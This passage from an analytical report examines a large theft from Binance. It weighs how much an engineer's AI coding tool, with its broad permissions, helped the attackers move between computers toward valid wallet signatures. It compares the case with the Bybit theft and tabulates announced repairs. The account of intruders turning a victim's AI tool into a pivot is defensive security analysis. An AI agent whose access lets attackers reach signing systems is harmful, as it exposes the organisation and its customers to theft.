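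The two views differ mainly on how likely the attackers would have been to obtain a suitable token without the AI tool before Binance caught them. If everything after that went as it did, this is also the probability that the theft would have happened without the tool. People who consider the tool decisive think the probability was low, perhaps 0.2, while people who emphasise the other routes think it was closer to 0.9. Nobody outside Binance can estimate it well, because that would require knowing what Engineer B's account could access and what the attackers had tried before 20 October. Records of several failed attempts would be evidence that the probability was low.

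The same number allows a rough comparison of safeguards. Removing the AI tool would have cut the expected loss to q × $6.34 billion. The hypothetical limit of $200 million an hour would have cut it to about 12 percent of $6.34 billion, if it had worked and the attackers had not bypassed it. Removing the tool would therefore have been the better protection only if q was below 0.12, which means the attackers would have failed almost nine times in ten without it. That is possible, but it is a strong assumption about intruders who had already fooled one engineer and had weeks to look around.

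This comparison considers only the theft of money. An intruder with access to engineers' computers can also steal customers' data or damage systems without requesting a signature. A limit on signing would not help there, but tighter permissions for the AI tool might.

### What the Bybit theft can show

In the Bybit theft, as in the Binance theft, the attackers got from a developer's computer to valid signatures without stealing the keys. Safe's investigation of the Bybit theft found that the developer's computer was compromised on 4 February 2025, 17 days before the theft. Neither Safe nor Bybit reported that the attackers had used a victim's AI tool.

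The Bybit theft refutes the claim that thieves need a victim's AI tool to steal more than a billion dollars through a developer's computer. It also makes the second view of the Binance theft more believable, because the FBI holds the same group responsible for both thefts, and the Bybit theft shows that the group could steal that much without such a tool.

The Bybit case does not show that the attackers could have carried out the Binance theft without the AI tool. Safe's developer had access to systems that controlled the page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. As far as anyone has reported, Engineer B had no comparable access, so the attackers had to get from his computer to someone else's. They used the AI tool for that step, which has no close equivalent in the Bybit case.

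Bybit is also a case in which the thieves succeeded. Intruders who take over an employee's computer, find no way further in and give up rarely make the news. Estimating how often such intruders get stuck without a victim's AI tool would require counting those failures as well, and a single successful theft doesn't show how many there were.

The Binance attackers took more than four times as much as the Bybit attackers. The sums depended on how much the wallets held and what the signatures allowed, so the difference is not evidence about AI.

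### What Binance says it has repaired

By early November, Binance had announced repairs for most of the failures the theft depended on. 채 gives a long list of them, and Cabral also reports that the company had decommissioned the affected engineers' credentials. Muncaster reports that Binance rebuilt the AI tool. The descriptions are short and mostly cover what Binance replaced, not how the replacements differ.

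| Failure | Repair that Binance has announced | Safeguard not mentioned in these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| June infection | Replaced the computer and credentials at the time | Extra protection for staff whose roles had leaked |
| Coding test on a work computer | Replaced the infected computers | Isolated machines for outside code; a promise not to punish reports |
| The AI tool's reach | Rebuilt the tool and its access controls | Details of its new permissions |
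| Nine days without detection | Expanded AI-based security monitoring | Decoy credentials |
| Deployment token | Revoked the exposed credentials | Narrower or shorter-lived tokens |
| Signing service | Rebuilt the affected wallet systems | A separate check on each request; a limit on amounts |
| Transfers after the halt | Revoked the malicious delegation | A ban on signing delegations; a rehearsed emergency procedure |

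The blanks in the last column are weak evidence that Binance has neglected those safeguards. After losing billions, Binance has good reason not to tell attackers how its new signing service works, and "rebuilt" could cover most of the items in the table. The investigation was also unfinished.

Replacing computers and revoking credentials was necessary, because the attackers might otherwise have come back the next day. But Binance had done both for Engineer A in June, and in October the attackers took over his new computer and found a token on it that they could use. If Binance has issued its wallet engineers new tokens with the same permissions as the old ones, another intruder who reaches one of their computers will have much the same opportunity.

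The investment in monitoring addresses a real failure, since Binance did not stop the attackers during the weeks they were on its systems. Better detection would help most before a theft begins. Binance did receive an alert once the transfers had started on 29 October, but most of the money still left within about 20 minutes.
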